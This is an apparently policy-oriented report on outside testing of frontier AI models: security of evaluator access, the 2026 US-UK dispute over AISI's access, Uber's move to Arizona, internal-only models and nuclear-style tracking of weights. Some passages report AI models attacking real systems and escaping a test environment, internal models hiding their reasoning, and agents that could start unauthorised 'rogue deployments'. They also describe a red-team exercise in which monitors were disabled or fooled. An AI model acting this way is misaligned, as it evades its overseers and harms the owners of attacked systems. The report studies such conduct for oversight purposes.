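A developer that refuses outside access can still suffer a leak through its employees, suppliers or customers. In the earlier example, ten evaluators created an 18% chance of a leak each year. If the developer's own operations carry a 10% chance, the combined risk is about 26%, and refusing all ten evaluators lowers it to 10%. If better security instead cut each evaluator's chance of a leak from 2% to 0.5%, the combined risk would fall to about 14%. Refusal would still be safer against theft, but only by about four percentage points, and the developer would lose whatever the evaluators might have found. These numbers are invented, and refusal would look more attractive if the security measures were less effective or the developer were better at protecting its own systems.

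The comparison differs for other risks.

| Risk | Effect of refusing outside access | Effect of safer access |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Closes one route; employees and hackers remain | Lets evaluators test the model without copying it |
| Distillation | Little, once customers can use the model | Limits and records the number of requests |
| Leaked training methods | Closes one route; former employees remain | Restricts what evaluators learn, but can't make them forget it |
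| Accidents with unsafeguarded models | Little, if the developer runs the same tests | Contains the model and stops runs that go wrong |
| Stolen or forgotten logins | Removes evaluators' logins | Makes logins expire and flags unusual use |
| Cost | Saves money | Adds spending on security and monitoring |

Refusing access to outside testers has the clearest benefit before release, when few people can use a model and each additional user adds more risk. Once the model is on sale, an evaluator with an ordinary account adds almost nothing to the risk that customers already create.

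Outsiders can also make a system more secure. OpenAI worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to find and fix weaknesses in its AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks. An independent security researcher told METR about its exposed data, and METR paid the researcher a reward.

### Secure rooms and remote access

Tlaie and Farrell prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave the building. They think compulsory visits across borders are unrealistic for now, because no international body oversees AI and governments would worry about spying. Voluntary arrangements are easier. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some confidential information for a study of risks inside the companies. The report covers March to June, when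 attackers were targeting METR.

Remote access can also be deep without giving the evaluator a copy of the model. Tlaie and Farrell call access "de facto white-box" when evaluators can submit programs to examine the model's internals and get back the results but not the weights. The developer can also limit the speed of the connection. Copying two terabytes at one megabit per second would take about 185 days, though the same connection could easily carry written answers. A speed limit wouldn't stop someone from taking a short description of a valuable training method.

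More ambitious designs are less certain to work. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look into. Tlaie and Farrell considered it the most promising way to keep the model and test data private, but said in 2025 that nobody knew whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. They judged homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, to be far from ready for modern language models.

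Security measures can also interfere with the test. Hurel and colleagues recommend recording and reviewing evaluators' sessions, which helps catch theft. But SecureBio keeps some test questions private so it can check whether a model performs unusually well on questions that others might have seen. If the developer records every request, it sees the private questions too. OpenAI sometimes agrees not to retain an evaluator's data, which protects the questions but leaves less evidence if someone misuses the login. An independent organisation could hold the records and open them only after a suspected breach, though both sides would have to trust it.

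Vetting and access tiers work best for established evaluators. Hurel and colleagues suggest checking an organisation's security before giving it access and requiring it to report breaches. A specialist firm can meet these conditions, but a small university group may not be able to afford them. If every kind of access required the same checks, the developer would have fewer independent critics and little extra protection for models that the public can already use.

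Hurel and colleagues conclude that outside access needs protections matched to each kind of test, and they reject a "blanket restriction". Their first recommendation is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. Google supported the paper, and staff from leading AI companies took part in the workshops behind it, so its conclusions are unlikely to reflect only what evaluators want.

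### When a developer can stop without warning

Advance notice is a bad idea when harm would continue during the notice period. If a model is attacking real computers or someone has stolen a login, the developer should end access first and explain afterwards. The same applies if the developer has good evidence that an evaluator is copying the model, because a warning would give the evaluator time to finish.

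Organisations on both sides already act this way. After discovering the stolen key, METR immediately revoked all of the researcher's access. The AI Security Institute contained the activity in its tests within about an hour of detecting it. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a monitoring warning about it is a false alarm. A guarantee of outside access that required a hearing before any interruption would be dangerous in such cases.

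Other reasons for withdrawing access leave time for notice. A developer knows months ahead that an old model is becoming expensive to run, and knows what its trade secrets are before it signs a contract. An unwelcome finding is not an emergency unless it reveals a danger that continued testing would make worse. Even then, the developer could let the evaluator continue after disabling the dangerous tool or moving the test to a sealed environment.

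Stopping without warning also doesn't justify staying silent afterwards. Anthropic had identified all three of its incidents by Friday 24 July, but told Irregular and the organisations concerned on Monday 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident involving OpenAI's model on 29 July. Earlier notice might have let the victims secure their systems sooner and let Irregular check its tests for other developers. Evaluators can be slow too. The AI Security Institute detected the unusual activity on 28 July and informed OpenAI on 3 August.

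An emergency stop should also preserve the evidence. When METR shut down the compromised machine, it made a copy for investigators, and it copied the researcher's laptop before wiping it. A developer can likewise switch off a dangerous model and keep its weights and logs.

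## The case for testing by national governments first, and the 2026 dispute over British access

Under a third view, a state body would examine each new model before any other outsider and decide who may see it next. Rishi Sunak, who created what is now the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as prime minister, argued for part of this in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He said companies can't "be left to mark their own homework" and called this "the job of democratic institutions". This supports state testing, but it doesn't follow that officials should also choose the other testers.

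The United States has come closer to full government-first testing. RUSI, which also published Hurel and colleagues' paper, describes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* a June 2026 executive order that gives US officials a preview of "covered models" before any other trusted partner. The preview is voluntary, and a classified threshold determines which models are covered.

### Why officials might go first

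Intelligence agencies know things about attackers that they can't share with a private evaluator, such as which networks a hostile state has already entered. State testers can use this knowledge to design better tests. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the security of a simulated company network that AISI uses to measure hacking ability. AISI told each model to take control of the company's research systems but planted no route for it to find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. But a private firm, SpecterOps, helped build the network, and nothing in the public description seems to depend on secrets. Classified knowledge may well improve such tests, but outsiders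 can't check by how much.

Governments are also used to protecting secrets. Their testers can hold security clearances and can face prison for leaking. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, said that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). That is a good reason for intelligence services to help developers protect their models, but a weaker reason for state testing, since a thief could still take the model from the developer.

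A state tester doesn't need fees from the developers it examines either. The British government, for example, has backed AISI with £360 million. But governments still have a financial interest in the industry. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister told the House of Lords in June that Britain was investing £1.6 billion in its own AI capabilities. RUSI reports that President Trump has favoured taking equity stakes in AI companies. If a government owned part of a developer, it could lose money whenever its own testers delayed a release.

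The most practical argument is that governments need time to prepare. If testers find that a model can break into a common type of network, officials can repair their own systems before criminals get the model. After AISI's tests, the NCSC advised organisations to take old systems offline and disconnect anything that doesn't need the internet. But when AISI published its results on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra had already been on sale for two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. Officials may have acted sooner, but the public warning came after the model went on sale. OpenAI said the public version had stricter safeguards than the one AISI tested.

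Any head start is also short. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a one-month preview gives a government five to eight months to prepare, instead of four to seven, before anyone can download an equivalent model.

### The export order of June 2026

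Ten days after the executive order, the US government went beyond making requests. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. RUSI reports that the directive cited national security, and that the two sides disagreed about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. To avoid compliance problems, Anthropic suspended access for every customer. One member of the House of Lords said Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes.

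AISI had tested both models before their release. But any researcher studying them through an ordinary account lost access along with everyone else, whatever their nationality. The models stayed off the global market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of Financial Times reporting.

The US government then set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release, as Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports. Google said it was taking part when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September.

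### Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to approved American organisations. The Financial Times soon reported that AISI had not received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release. Anthropic declined to comment on the Financial Times' story, but it had already said that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but nobody had confirmed this. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the previous week.

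Later that month AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that AISI did not have Anthropic's latest model. According to Mint, he added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including Astra, and credited this access to its "trusted relationships".

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. An unnamed senior US official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House replied immediately. Anthropic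 said Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" but did not explain why. The British government said it was still working closely with the United States and both companies.

It is unclear how many models the request affected. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Neither company had replied to his questions when the article appeared. US testers may have finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release, so the British test doesn't disprove the official's claim about a standing policy. American customers, however, had Mythos 5.1 while AISI was still waiting for it.

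On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* and Butcher repeated the story. They describe the earlier American step as a ban or an order, whereas Politico had described it as a request. The difference matters because a company can legally refuse a request. But after the events of June, Anthropic had good reason to think an order might follow.

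Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. By 11 October, 40 days had passed since the launch of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI has since said that AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, so Britain again had early access to at least one company's models. These accounts don't establish whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

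De Zoete's letter is on-the-record evidence that AISI did not have access to the model. The evidence for the American request comes from unnamed officials, although they came from two governments and spoke to different news organisations. The evidence that the request caused Anthropic's decision is weaker. The October reports attribute the decision to the request, but Anthropic has not confirmed this in any of these accounts.

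### What the dispute shows about withdrawal

If the later reports are right, Anthropic withheld a model from British testers because its own government had asked it to, though anyone following the news in early September would have concluded that the company had chosen to avoid them. Outsiders who know only that a company has stopped sharing a model can easily blame the wrong party.

If a government holds back every new model until its own agencies finish testing it, it delays flawed and sound models alike, so the delay isn't a warning sign, unlike in the earlier example of 100 systems. An order prompted by a suspected fault, like the one in June, gives outsiders more information about the model.

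Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI can't compel companies to share models, so it relies on their goodwill. This was a problem from the start. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite an agreement at the AI summit Britain hosted in November 2023, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. In 2026 AISI needed the White House's goodwill as well. A British law requiring access might have helped with reluctant companies in 2024, but it would have been less useful against a US export order, because a company can't obey two governments that demand opposite things.

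AISI's lack of regulatory power may even have helped it gain access. RUSI says developers are reluctant to give access to the European Union's AI Office because it is a regulator. Excluding AISI would also deprive the American government of the work of a much larger team than its own. AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

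### Would state testers tell the public?

State testers can be as selective as companies about what they publish, and British ministers seem readier to discuss access when the news is good. In January 2026, Narayan faced a parliamentary question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan's reply that the government gives no "running commentary" on such access, for commercial and security reasons, and that AISI aims to publish results where possible. Yet in June a minister told the Lords that AISI had received Mythos and Fable early, and in September the Cabinet Office volunteered that AISI had tested Astra.

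Parliament has also had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. The House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI in July. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complained to de Zoete that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when members were away.

Supporters can reply that criminals could learn how to attack from some results. AISI has also published quickly, and with caveats that weaken its findings. It released its results on the first Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced the model. In its December report, AISI disclosed that it had misconfigured a router, which gave the models an easier start than intended, and that the network had no human defenders. Security can justify leaving out the details of an attack, but it doesn't justify refusing to say which models AISI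 has tested once they are on sale, since attackers would learn nothing from a list of names and dates.

### Countries further back in the queue

When one government tests a model first, the others have less time before release. Suppose a developer finishes a model six weeks before release and American agencies take four of them. British testers then have ten working days, half of what the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. If they use all ten, a third country gets no time. After the June order, the European Commission said that security was a shared problem and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. RUSI warns that excluded countries may turn to open-weight models, including Chinese ones, or try to build their own. Either choice would leave Washington with less control.

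Governments could shorten the queue by testing at the same time, but that wouldn't work if Washington wants to repair its own systems before any other country learns what a model can do. They could also share results. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This could help countries without their own testers, but Britain can't pass on a model that an American company hasn't shared.

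### Political pressure

According to the press accounts, AISI lost its access because of a White House decision and regained it because a minister lobbied. The quality of its testing doesn't seem to have mattered much. Companies face political pressure too. RUSI argues that a developer has little room to refuse a "voluntary" preview when the US government has just labelled it a supply-chain risk, as it did Anthropic. A developer may also agree because a good relationship with officials helps it win contracts. A tester that answers to a president can find it hard to delay a popular American product, and Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

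Published rules would remove some of this pressure. A government could state which models it wants to see, how long its review may take, and who decides when testers in allied countries can start. But the US order's threshold is classified, so companies and allies can't tell whether officials are applying it consistently.

Supporters of state testing can also argue that governments, unlike companies, answer to voters. The British side of the dispute gives them some evidence, since AISI's director had to tell a parliamentary committee that he didn't have the model. But British MPs can't summon the US National Cyber Director, whose office reportedly made the request.

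## Moving a system to another jurisdiction or into internal use

A regulator's powers usually stop at the border, so a company that dislikes one state's rules can test its system in another. Uber did this with self-driving cars in 2016. Federal investigators later examined its testing in detail, so this is the best-documented case of relocation.

### Uber's move from California to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit California required. It argued that it didn't need one because an operator sat in the driver's seat of each car. DW's *Uber in SF squabble* (2016) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles spent the next week demanding that Uber stop and apply for a permit. Meanwhile, a video showed one of the cars rolling through a red light. KQED's *Uber Pulls Self-Driving Cars From S.F. Streets, Sends Them to Arizona*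 reports that the department revoked the registrations of 16 cars on 21 December, saying Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles.

The department's director offered to speed up Uber's permit application, so the department wasn't trying to drive the company out. Uber instead put the cars on trucks to Arizona the next morning. It had already warned that it might take the cars somewhere with friendlier rules. The company announced the move itself and welcomed the support of Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*), so both the withdrawal and the reason for it were public.

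Uber's earlier testing in Arizona was less visible. 12 News obtained emails from August 2016 in which an Uber executive told the governor's deputy chief of staff that tests would begin that weekend and asked for "someone discreet" in the Phoenix police whom the company could inform. ABC15 reported that Uber started those tests without telling the public. The governor's office called the suggestion of secret testing "completely false" and said the governor's support for Uber was one of his most visible policies. Both accounts can be true, because a governor can publicly support an industry without announcing that a particular test has begun.

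Outsiders learned less about the cars in Arizona than they would have in California. A company testing in California had to apply for a permit, show that it had already tested in controlled conditions, and train operators to monitor the car. It also had to report crashes and, each year, how often the automated system had disengaged. Arizona asked for no application. Its 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, direct the car's movement if necessary.

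### What investigators found after the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

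The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier positions. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then delayed braking for a second. Uber had built in this delay so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent braking. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Avoiding the collision therefore depended on the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone.

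The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs had contributed. In autumn 2017 Uber had gone from two people per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

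Another contributing factor was the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing". Uber's self-driving division had no corporate safety plan, and no state official had asked for one. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application explaining how they would deal with inattentive operators, and have experts review it before testing began. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but Uber had already stopped them. As of November 2019, any other company could still test in Arizona the way Uber had.

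This is good evidence that the cars were operating where nobody outside the company examined its safety plans. It is much weaker evidence that moving them caused Herzberg's death. Uber cut to a single operator roughly nine months after the move, and the crash came fifteen months after it. Uber was already testing in Arizona before the revocation in California, so it might well have had cars in Tempe anyway. It also obtained a California permit in March 2017 and resumed testing in that state.

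California's rules might not have prevented the crash either. As the NTSB describes them, they required a trained operator who actively monitored the car, but not a second person. Uber had trained its operator and already banned phones. A reviewer in California could have asked how the company enforced that ban, but we can't know whether one would have. The NTSB says no comprehensive study has examined how well state rules work. It also cites criticism of California's annual count of disengagements, which could tempt a developer to leave the automated system in control for longer than is safe.

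Uber also tested in Pennsylvania, which provides some evidence of what a review can do. After the crash, the state set up a voluntary permit process, and all six companies testing there applied. Officials asked each company for more information or clarification before granting a permit. Uber returned to the roads there in December 2018 with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. But it had also been through internal and external reviews by then, so these precautions can't be credited to the permit process alone.

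### The Bing test in India

A company can also test a system in another country without saying which model it contains. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020.

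Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made a more serious claim in a 2024 New York Times article. He said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board", which was supposed to review new models for major risks before their public release. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that Kokotajlo said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. It adds that this was his only specific complaint in the article, and that Microsoft denied it.

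Microsoft initially told The New York Times that the tests in India did not involve GPT-4. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) reports that the company confirmed they did after the New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026. According to Madhyamam's summary, the investigation drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, and found that Microsoft had gone ahead with the test without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't mentioned it.

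Microsoft's confirmation is strong evidence that GPT-4 was in the test, because the company had good reason to keep denying it. The claim that the joint safety board had not cleared it rests on Kokotajlo's account and the New Yorker's reporting. None of this establishes that Microsoft chose India to escape scrutiny. It had been testing chat features there for about two years, and the board was supposed to review new models wherever they were released. The case shows more clearly that outsiders could have done little. An Indian researcher who noticed strange answers from Bing in late 2022 could not have known whether they came from an older chat model or from an unreleased one that the board had yet to approve.

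### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may avoid outside testing by keeping a model for internal use, because most outside tests take place shortly before a public release. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out that these testers mostly access models through an external interface, while many of the risks depend on how the developer uses the model internally.

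Internal use is also growing. Charnock and colleagues cite Stix and colleagues (2025), among others, for the claim that developers increasingly use their most capable models for safety-critical tasks and to automate parts of their own research. Stix and colleagues were particularly concerned about automated research. If AI speeds up AI development, a company's internal systems could become far more capable than anything the public has seen, and outsiders would have little chance to notice.

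Developers often have good reasons to keep a model in-house. It may be unfinished, too expensive to offer to customers, or too dangerous to release. Suppose a developer plans to release a model, but internal tests show that it doesn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. The developer shelves the release but keeps the base model (the model from which it trains finished versions) for further training.

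A careful developer should shelve a model that oversteps its limits, and doing so should not be treated as evasion. But any outside test scheduled around the release would lose its deadline, and the testers might no longer have a model to test. If the developer then trained a successor from the same base, the fault might carry over, so anyone testing the successor would want to know where it came from and what the earlier tests had found.

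Press reports suggest that some unreleased models are already hard to control. Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that some internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. These are allegations from unnamed people about models that outsiders can't examine. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

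### An assessment that doesn't wait for a release

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is the most direct attempt so far to test such models from outside. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

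Much of the evidence was unavailable to ordinary users. The companies told METR how they used agents internally and privately reported some incidents of misbehaviour. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving agent and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attack almost immediately. METR found that the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a monitor could read something similar to those notes.

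METR considers this kind of exercise more promising than assessing one model at its public release, because the exercise can be repeated at the same company at intervals. A developer can't avoid an assessment of everything it runs by keeping its best model in-house, though it can still decline to take part. METR also relied on the companies for some of its evidence, including their statements that they had not deliberately trained the models' written reasoning to look readable. If one of those statements were wrong, monitoring would be less reliable than METR concluded.

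The findings also go out of date quickly. METR did the assessment in February and March, and in July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, which ran from August to October. Charnock and colleagues go further, proposing that embedded evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and open a targeted investigation after a serious incident or a material change. Under that approach, giving a shelved model new permissions inside the company could trigger a review.

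### How nuclear inspectors follow material that moves

Charnock and colleagues mention international nuclear safeguards as a precedent for on-site assessment. They are also a precedent for keeping track of something after it moves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and much of its work resembles bookkeeping. The operator of a plant records what enters and leaves each area, the government reports these figures to the agency, and inspectors compare them with their own measurements:

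material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a store starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. It should have 90 kg at the end of the year, according to its records. If inspectors measure 89.8 kg, 0.2 kg is unaccounted for. Their instruments are never exact, so they check whether measurement error could explain the gap. They also compare the gap with 8 kg, the amount the agency treats as possibly enough for a bomb.

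Measuring every container on every visit would take too long, so inspectors seal containers after measuring them. One common seal is a wire closed with a metal cap. Inspectors record the unique pattern of marks inside the cap beforehand and check it when they remove the seal. Electronic seals send light through a loop of optical fibre and log the time of any break. A determined person can open either kind, but it's hard to do without leaving evidence. Cameras in tamper-evident cases record the places where material could move. As long as the seals and recordings are intact, inspectors can rely on the last measurement. They call this continuity of knowledge.

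A country under full safeguards that plans to export more than a small amount of nuclear material must normally notify the International Atomic Energy Agency at least two weeks before preparing the shipment. Inspectors can then measure and seal the material before it leaves. The receiving country reports its arrival, and the agency compares the two countries' figures.

If a seal breaks or a camera loses power, inspectors have to count and weigh the items again, measure their radiation, or send samples to a laboratory. These checks show what is there now but not what happened in the meantime. In June 2022 Iran removed IAEA cameras from several sites, including workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency later said it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran had produced and could not restore it. Inspectors could still count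 the centrifuges at the sites they visited, but they had no reliable total to compare with that count.

### What tracking weights would require

An evaluator who wanted to follow a model from one setting to another could borrow most of these methods.

| Nuclear safeguards | Equivalent for weights | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stock records | A register of every stored copy and every version trained from it | Copies that nobody declares |
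| Seals | A digital fingerprint of the file and a tamper-evident log of who opened it | Changes to filters, tools or permissions |
| Cameras | Logs of which computers run the model, and for what purpose | Computers outside the logging system |
| Notice of transfers | Notice before a model goes to another company, country or internal role | Moves that the developer conceals |
| Re-measurement | The original tests, repeated in the new setting | What the model did before the retest |

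The stock records would be the hardest to reproduce for model weights. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the store is 8 kg short, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged. An inspector could find every registered copy in place, with the right fingerprint, a month after someone had taken another copy abroad. Tracking weights therefore means monitoring the connections through which they could leave and the computers that could run them.

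Inspectors monitoring a data centre's computer use would find a large training run much more easily than a small deployment. A data centre with 10,000 specialised chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 99% of them, 72,000 would remain unexplained. Running one copy of a model on eight chips for the whole month takes 5,760 chip-hours, so twelve undeclared copies could fit within the gap. To find a small deployment, inspectors would need logs from individual machines that the developer couldn't edit.

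Even a little further training changes a model's weights and therefore its fingerprint, though the model may behave almost as before. The register would need to record which model each version came from. Otherwise a developer could retrain a shelved model, rename it, and present it to evaluators with no link to the earlier results.

Retesting a model is easier than remeasuring plutonium in one respect, because an evaluator can rerun a standard set of questions without handling radioactive material. But the retest has to use the model as it operates in its new setting. If engineers have given an internal agent access to the company's code and removed a filter, an evaluator who sends questions through the old public interface won't learn much about the risk. An embedded evaluator with the access to agent logs and internal models that Charnock and colleagues propose could assess it better.

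An evaluator's right to retest a model would have to continue after the model moves. California could no longer oversee Uber's tests when they moved to Arizona, because its permit rules applied only to Californian roads. A contract between an evaluator and a developer could cover every site where the developer or a hosting company runs the model, including sites abroad. The contract couldn't override an export order, as the dispute over British access showed, but it could require the developer to tell the evaluator that the model had moved, unless the order forbade that too.

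A complete register would be valuable to a thief because it would show where every copy of the weights was stored. The developer could keep the detailed version on its own premises and let evaluators inspect it there. The evaluators could publish only what the public needs to know, such as how many internal models the developer runs and which ones outsiders have tested.

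## How access has been granted, cut short and revoked

Developers have usually given outside evaluators between three days and three weeks with a new model before its release. Known cases of a company revoking access are rarer, and most involve researchers who tested without an invitation rather than the firms and institutes that test by arrangement.

### Days and weeks before release

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and a person only spot-checked it, so the list should be treated with some caution, but it quotes the original reports.

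| Model and release | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
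| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

None of these tests lasted the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it first received four weeks before release. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days between November and February, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The list omits tests of undisclosed length.

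A short access period can leave an evaluator with nothing to report. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded the longest access that each company had given any evaluator as of November 2025. It was two to three weeks for OpenAI, three to five weeks for Google and more than five weeks for xAI. But Google and xAI didn't name their evaluators, so outsiders can't check those two figures with them. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

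When companies described the depth of access they gave evaluators, it was black-box. OpenAI let evaluators query GPT-5 with its filters on or off, and offered a version without safety training. Google switched off the filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro but capped the number of requests.

Evaluators got somewhat more access in 2026. In June, OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw written reasoning. According to METR (2026), OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up the surrounding software and updated answers to questions about risks inside the company. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research, and a separate AISI evaluation of how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

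Developers also kept some control over the results. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said it changed none of its conclusions in response, but warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. Google's own experts rated the severity of its outside testers' findings and wrote the reports. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that its evaluators could publish without approval once a model was released.

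Short testing windows are weak evidence that developers avoid scrutiny. A developer normally sets the length of a test before the evaluator has found anything, so the length can't be a reaction to a bad result. A company rushing to launch a model may also have a near-final version only a week before release. Anthropic described the arrangements for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". But a developer that always offers less time than a thorough test needs can advertise outside testing while running less risk of an unwelcome finding.

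### Researchers who lost their accounts

Uninvited researchers don't have to negotiate a testing period, but they depend on ordinary user accounts, which a company can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of the work needed to find safety faults, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. The rules were meant to stop criminals but made no clear exception for research.

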